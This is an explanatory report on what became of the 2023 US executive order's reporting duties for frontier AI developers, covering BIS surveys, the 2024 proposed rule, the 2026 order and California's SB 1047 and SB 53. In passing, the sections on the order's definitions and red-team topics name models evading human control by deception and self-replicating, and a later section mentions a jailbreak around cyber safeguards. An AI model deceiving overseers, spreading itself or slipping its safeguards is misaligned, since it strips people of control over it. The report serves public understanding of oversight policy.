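# What became of the 2023 US order's reporting duties for frontier AI developers in later state and federal law

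## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and this one covered subjects from hiring and housing to intellectual property and health care. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make leading AI developers report to the federal government on the models they were training or planned to train, the security around those models, and the results of their safety tests.

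President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws for the same kind of company, and several bills are before Congress. How much of the order's reporting scheme survives in these laws and bills depends on what it required. Its requirements were more specific, and in places narrower, than officials' and reporters' summaries suggested at the time.

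### Models, weights, compute and red teams

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, for example a question into an answer. Its outputs depend on numbers inside it, many billions of them in the largest models. The developer's computers set these numbers in training, by repeatedly running the model on a large body of data, measuring how far its outputs fall from the desired ones and adjusting the numbers a little. The final numbers are the model weights. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. Weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, so a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

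A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. The same model may translate a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Its developers cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do, and they discover much of it by testing.

Part of that work is red-team testing, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get the model to help with a dangerous task or to make its safeguards fail. The order's definition covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as deliberate misuse.

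Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order counted operations on both whole numbers (integer operations) and numbers with a decimal point (floating-point operations). The totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can work out the figure before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. Compute is therefore a convenient test for a reporting duty that has to apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

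### The reports on models

The order's duties applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. A model met the definition if it was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of unlabeled data from other parts), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

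The definition gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control by deception. A model capable of such tasks met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as refusing requests for weapon designs.

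Companies had to report any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models. Because this included planned activities, the government would learn of a model before it existed. The same report had to cover the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process. Besides the risk of theft, an intruder could alter the data or code during training and change how the finished model behaves, perhaps without the developer noticing.

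Companies also had to report who owned the weights of a dual-use foundation model, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on another firm's servers.

The remaining duty for developers, and the one that drew the most public attention, was to report the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved the model's results. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing, which the reports then had to follow. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects. The first was lowering the barriers for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The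 second was discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of such flaws. The third was "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", which seems aimed at models that act through other programs rather than only write text. The fourth was self-replication or propagation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself or spread to other machines.

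This list does not match the examples in the definition. Only the definition includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the deception of human overseers. The interim list also did not require companies to run any tests. It covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that at the end of January 2024 the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. The government could therefore expect developers to use different methods, which would make their results hard to compare.

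Section 4.2(a) called for information "on an ongoing basis" and did not require a report, review or approval before a model's release. Accounts at the time, however, often described it as a duty to share test results before release. Shepardson (2024) described it that way for Reuters, and Carrier Management carried remarks from an interview in which Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before the public got them.

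### Computing clusters and the thresholds

The order required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. A computing cluster is a group of specialized chips with links fast enough for them to work on the same task at once and constantly exchange data. Training a very large model takes thousands of such chips. The duty was not limited to AI developers, so a cloud company that rented out its cluster and trained no model of its own would have to report too.

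Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these interim thresholds applied:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models that learn primarily from biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
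- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of that maximum. Biological models are usually much smaller than general ones, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them.

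In practice, the thresholds rather than the definition determined which models were covered. The interim rule applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it could help build a weapon. State legislatures later adopted this figure in their own laws, so it has remained in use after the order ended.

Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers, directly or through a foreign reseller, to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) summarizes the proposal, which would also require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

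### The Defense Production Act and the January 2024 survey

A President needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies by order. For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government secure what it needs for national defense. Section 705 of the act allows the President to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Congress added in 2003 that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before using this power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

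An earlier executive order had delegated the authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also runs export controls. BIS had long used it to survey defense suppliers and added the AI reports to the same program. It therefore had to explain how a commercial developer's safety tests related to the defense industry, which it did in the notice of its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). According to BIS, makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies would produce enough foundation models for them, whether those models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill, and whether a hostile actor could disable or manipulate them. BIS also said the government had to prepare for adversaries who might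 use such models to develop weapons. Critics disputed that the old statute authorized the requirements. In a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz called them novel and objected that Congress had never expressly enacted them.

The statute made the reports both mandatory and confidential. Under its survey regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every answer as confidential and may not publish or disclose one unless the Under Secretary in charge decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that willfully fails to answer faces the same penalties, and BIS can also issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. A company cannot refuse to answer because of a private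 non-disclosure agreement, and it has not complied if it gives only aggregate figures where BIS asked for specific ones. BIS may exempt some recipients, including firms less than a year old and those with no physical presence in the United States.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put the duties into effect. BIS dates its survey to 26 January. The survey was a mandatory questionnaire for companies that the agency had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. But on 29 January, Shepardson reported that the department planned to send the survey requests soon and that companies would have 30 days to respond. The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now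 had to share the information.

A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told an audience at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the survey would require companies to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", according to a Wired report quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. The survey was a single questionnaire, so it could not track every new model. It captured what companies were doing and planning in early 2024, and BIS later called it a pilot survey.

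In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed (*Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The announcement named no company and gave no findings, as one would expect of confidential reports. It shows that the government received information, but outsiders cannot tell from it how detailed the reports were or whether any official acted on them.

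### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed a regulation that would have turned the single survey into continuing reports. It released the proposal on 9 September 2024 and published it two days later, with a month for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the rule as a way to keep pace with developments in AI. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

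Reporting would have started with a short notice by email. Anyone who planned a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months would have had to notify BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The notices would also have had to cover activities from the previous quarter. This schedule would usually have given the government some months' warning, but a company could have planned and begun a run between two notice dates, before BIS heard of it.

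The company would provide the substantive information by answering questions that BIS sent after each notice. It would have 30 calendar days to answer all the questions, 14 days to correct any incomplete answer, and seven days, which could be extended, to provide any clarification BIS requested. A company that had given notice but then had nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

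The questions had to cover the order's three subjects for developers: model training and how it was protected, model weights and how they were protected, and red-team results and the related measures taken. BIS added an open-ended fourth subject, covering other information on the safety and reliability of models or on risks to national security. The order's four test topics, which ranged from biological weapons to self-replication, do not appear in the text of the draft regulation, but the accompanying explanation lists them as information the government required.

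BIS also used the power to adjust the thresholds. The proposal kept 10^26 operations for general models and specified that one multiplication plus one addition, the basic step of a neural network's arithmetic, counts as two operations. Training included fine-tuning as well as the initial run. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum speed of the links between machines and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the cluster's computing threshold in the industry's usual unit, as 100 exaflops.

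| Threshold for | 2023 order (interim) | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations a second; links over 100 gigabits a second; one data center | More than 10^20 operations a second; links over 300 gigabits a second; no single-site condition |

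BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, unless the Secretary raised the thresholds. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together and gave no separate figure in dollars. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

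BIS worried more about the information than the paperwork, calling it "extremely sensitive" and asking the public how to collect and store it. A file with the training plans, security arrangements and weaknesses of every leading American model would be a target for spies. The rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked, so the January 2024 survey was the only mandatory collection that BIS completed under section 4.2(a).

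### The elements of the order's reporting system

Section 4.2 and the measures that carried it out come down to seven elements:

1. Trigger: the duties applied to models above a set amount of training compute, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
2. Advance notice: developers had to report training they planned as well as training under way, and how they protected it.
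3. Weights: developers had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how they guarded them.
4. Test results: developers had to report what their red-team tests had found and what they had done to meet safety objectives.
5. Clusters: anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models.
6. Confidential federal recipient: the reports went to BIS, which had to keep them secret unless secrecy would harm the national defense.
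7. Updatable thresholds: the Secretary of Commerce could change the technical conditions, and had to review them regularly, without a new act of Congress.

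## What did the revocation end, and what does the federal government learn from developers now?

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also canceled many of Joe Biden's other orders and memoranda. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review their actions under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

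In March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to Congress under two emergency-powers statutes, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He probably did so because section 4.2(c) of the order, which covered the foreign customers of cloud companies, rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the developers' reporting duties.

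### The instruction and the power behind it

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, but companies' legal duty to respond came from the BIS survey. Trump's revocation of the order withdrew that direction to the Secretary. No regulation yet required companies to report again after the survey, so the revocation mostly prevented future reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to collect those reports through a rule it proposed in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule's identification number is RIN 0694-AJ55, which stays with a regulation from proposal to completion. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule under that number or formally withdrawn the proposal. Whether it was withdrawn hardly matters to companies, because a proposed rule is not binding.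 A later administration could in principle take it up again, though after more than two years it would probably have to ask for new comments.

The government still has the power to demand information under section 705 of the act, and Trump did not revoke the older executive order that delegates this power to the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new order from the President. No such survey has become public since January 2025. The answers from 2024 remain confidential because the secrecy rule is in the statute.

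Unlike most statutes, the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. A few sections are permanent, but section 705 is not. Congress let the act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

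It is unclear whether Congress extended the Defense Production Act past September. A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September carried some expiring programs to 11 December 2026. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) mentions a technology fund and powers to share cybersecurity information, but not this act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in late October the administration was still directing money from the act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. This is weak evidence that the act was in force, because an agency can sometimes spend money that Congress provided earlier.

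A lapse might matter less for section 705 than for the rest of the act, because the section entitles the President to information while the act is in effect and for two years afterward. On a plain reading, BIS could keep sending surveys until September 2028 even if Congress did nothing. A company unwilling to answer could argue that section 705 had expired with the rest of the act.

### Did the act ever support these reports?

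Senator Ted Cruz objected in 2024 that Congress had never enacted such requirements. The Defense Production Act lets the President make factories fill military orders first and pay for new production capacity, and section 705 lets the government collect the information it needs for those tasks. A chatbot company's test of whether its product would help a terrorist has little to do with filling military orders. On this view, the Biden administration used a procurement law to start regulating the safety of a consumer product.

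BIS answered in the proposed rule that the supply and reliability of AI models are a proper subject for an industrial survey because defense suppliers depend on those models. The act's 2003 clause on studies of industry also helps BIS's case, as does its definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

How well this answer holds up depends on what developers must report. Questions about training plans and computing clusters are close to those BIS asks in any industrial survey, which cover what a company makes and how much it could make. Questions about the security of model weights also fit, because a supplier is less reliable if an enemy can steal or alter its product. The red-team results on biological weapons fit least well, because they concern the harm a model could do to the public and reveal little about supply. The proposed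 rule was probably on weaker legal ground than the 2024 survey, because quarterly reports with no end date look more like regulation than a single survey does, which looks like a study. No court has ruled on any of this, and no company is known to have challenged the survey.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

A week before Trump took office, BIS issued a separate measure, an export control called the AI Diffusion Rule. Export controls require companies to get a license before sending listed goods or technology abroad. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The weight controls applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the 2023 order.

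The weight control overlapped only partly with the order's duty to report on weights. Developers would have had to apply for a license before sending weights to many foreign destinations, so BIS would have learned where those weights were going. It would have learned nothing about weights that stayed in the United States, or about how developers guarded them.

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The formal rescission seems to have taken longer. In 2026 the government's list of planned regulations still included a plan to rescind the rule, according to *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, from the trade site BTW Media. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, that the administration was not enforcing the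 Biden-era controls on models. The control on model weights may therefore remain in the regulations, but the government learns nothing from it.

### Testing by agreement

The federal government also tests some models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements depend on the companies' consent, not the 2023 order, so the revocation did not cancel them.

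The government can learn more from access to a model than from a report. Its testers can look for dangers that the developer missed, and they can run the same test on models from different companies, which would make the results easier to compare than those reported under the 2023 order. But companies can decline to sign the agreements, which do not require them to disclose what they plan to train next, how they protect their weights or what computers they own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements also did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

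### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The announcement started the process that led to a new executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Trump signed the order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defense of government networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

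One is a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself doesn't define the term or set a compute threshold.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". During this period, the government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property. The developer can work with the government to choose the partners, who get the model early, possibly well before the public does, so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical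 infrastructure.

The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. The 2023 order did cite a statute as authority for its reporting requirements.

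The Congressional Research Service found some of the tasks in the new order similar to those in the 2023 one. But developers' reports under the 2023 order had to cover biological weapons and self-replication as well as software flaws, while the 2026 benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Service describes this narrower focus as part of a shift from AI safety to the security of systems against attack.

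Under the 2023 order, a developer could tell from its own compute figures whether it had to report. The new order's test is secret, so a developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask, which tells the government that the model exists. That inquiry is the closest thing in the new order to advance notice of training, and a developer that never asks gives no notice.

Companies that take part may reveal more than the order mentions. The Congressional Research Service expects that officials could ask them about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-team tests. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract attackers, a concern BIS raised about its own reports in 2024.

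### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The government took a more coercive step on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, BIS cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July. Lawfare reported that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The Diffusion Rule had listed model weights, but only as a general category, and it was never enforced.

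BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The legal difficulty is whether answering a user's question releases any technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. The user gets a reply but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreign nationals from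 every country.

Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access starts to look like transferring technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June.

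The episode gave the government control over access to a model, but no regular information. BIS did not create a reporting duty for Anthropic or anyone else, or publish a standard other developers could use to judge when they might receive such a letter. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon. It called on Commerce to publish its criteria for restricting a model as part of the framework due by 1 August.

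### GPT-5.6 and the claim of de facto licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had requested this, and that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reported that the company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

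Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. He says the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. In his view, the government's treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat, so other companies have little freedom to refuse. Conner repeated the argument in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Right-leaning critics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

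The argument describes the pressure on companies better than it describes the law. By late June every developer had seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market with one letter, and OpenAI then held back a planned public launch. But OpenAI was complying with a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Commerce's stated reason for the letter to Anthropic was a security flaw, not a refusal to join a testing program. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If this is licensing, it lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that would let a company plan for it.

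The GPT-5.6 case shows that officials do learn about new models before release, at least from OpenAI. Conner notes that the 2023 order, which Trump had campaigned against, imposed only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, and that both were small compared with the new program. But the earlier duties were written down, so developers could look up what they had to report, and the public could at least know what the government was asking.

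### The unpublished framework

An official told CBS News that the administration had completed the voluntary framework at the start of August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration did not publish the text. After a White House meeting with large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. The 2023 order's thresholds made no exception for open models.

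Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, claiming that every page was exempt.

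The White House had to supply an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before its release. The first was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were approving recipients before then. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The 2023 order never required developers to report their customers.

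The remaining record is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version. It includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government has withheld the entire record, so the index does not show whether the draft would have required developers to report anything or whether officials considered using the Defense Production Act again.

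The framework still appears to be secret in early December 2026, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, which companies take part or what they have agreed to hand over. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train models to do well or badly on it, and might help attackers too. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough compute or capability level so that developers know when to expect a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes.

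### What Washington was owed in 2024 and what it gets in late 2026

In early 2024 a company that received the BIS survey had to answer. No known federal measure now imposes such a duty on frontier developers as a class. Instead, the government has early access to some models and has shown that it is willing to restrict a model that worries it. Officials may learn more from this access about what a finished model can do than they did from the old reports, at least in cybersecurity. They learn less about earlier stages, including planned training runs, the security of a company's model weights and the size of its computing clusters. The table compares the 2024 duties with the arrangements known to exist in late 2026, though participants in the secret framework may be asked for more.

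| Subject | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Duty to report current and planned training | No known duty; a developer may ask whether a model under development is covered |
| Security of training and weights | Duty to report protections, and who owns and possesses the weights | No known duty |
| Safety tests | Duty to report the results of any red-team tests, and the measures taken | No known duty to report results; the government can run its own tests on models that developers share |
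| Computing clusters | Duty to report location and total computing power | No known duty |
| Access to models before release | No duty | By consent, under the CAISI agreements or for up to 30 days under the June 2026 order |
| Early customers | No duty | Some companies have supplied customer lists, from which the government approves trusted partners |

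## How did frontier AI reporting move into state law?

The first state bill began before Biden signed the 2023 order. In September 2023, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which sets out what a legislator plans to do but imposes no duties. He introduced the full version, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, about three months after the order. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that Wiener said the bill drew heavily on the order, and that the lack of a unified federal law on AI safety motivated him.

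### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 went well beyond reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that April. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or carry out a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. If it could, it would have had to certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

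A developer that could not rule out critical harm had to have safeguards in place before training. These included security against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol, with a copy for the state office. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not start training.

The bill changed over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed outside audits from 2028 and a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the state's work. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate a day later, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It still required safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to publish redacted records, and the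 state's Attorney General could have asked for the full ones. The bill also put duties on operators of computing clusters.

According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the bill was so contentious because it would have created new legal liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harms. Critics also worried about the shutdown rule's effect on open-source models, and about whether cloud companies would end up monitoring their customers and learning about their own competitors' business.

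Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

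He rejected the view that California had no role in addressing such risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on evidence. He cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, as an example of work in progress. Less than four months later, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which weakened the case for waiting for federal action.

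### The California Report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. The group published its findings on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

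The "trust" half reflects that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so a sensible policy draws on their expertise. The "verify" half draws on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it argued that a company with a commercial interest in a product should not be the only one able to judge its risks.

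They therefore wanted developers to publish their safety and security practices and the results of tests before release. They also thought that outside researchers should be able to examine models without fear of being sued or banned, that employees who raise concerns should have legal protection, and that a government system should collect reports of harm after release. They thought voluntary disclosure was falling short. A 2024 index had given major developers average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about their efforts to reduce those risks.

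The 2023 order had relied on confidential reports, but Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosure should often be public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources to look for it. They still allowed for confidential reports to government where publication would reveal commercial secrets.

They also addressed the objection that publishing documents changes nothing by itself, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They answered that public information lets many people hold a company to account, provided someone has a plan for using it. That is a fair answer, but it depends on outsiders having the time and skill to read the documents and some means of acting on them.

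The report also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had found missing. Developers' own documents had become more worrying since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

### SB 53

Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he amended it to include the report's findings, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The timing helped him because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

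The new SB 53 left out the liability rules, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. It required developers to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, calls this a "light-touch approach". The committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

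By September, the bill no longer required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025), lists a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Among other changes, Wiener had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's coverage with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature.

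Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed the bill unless it changed further. SB 53 placed its main duties on companies with high revenue, and the groups quoted the California Report's warning that rules based on a company's size could miss small developers of risky models, such as China's DeepSeek. The groups also feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the reports submitted to the state. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote in its letter that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

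Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The new law did little to address his main objection to SB 1047, since it still selected models by training compute and was easier on small companies than the earlier bill. This suggests that SB 1047 failed more because its duties were heavy than because of how it selected models.

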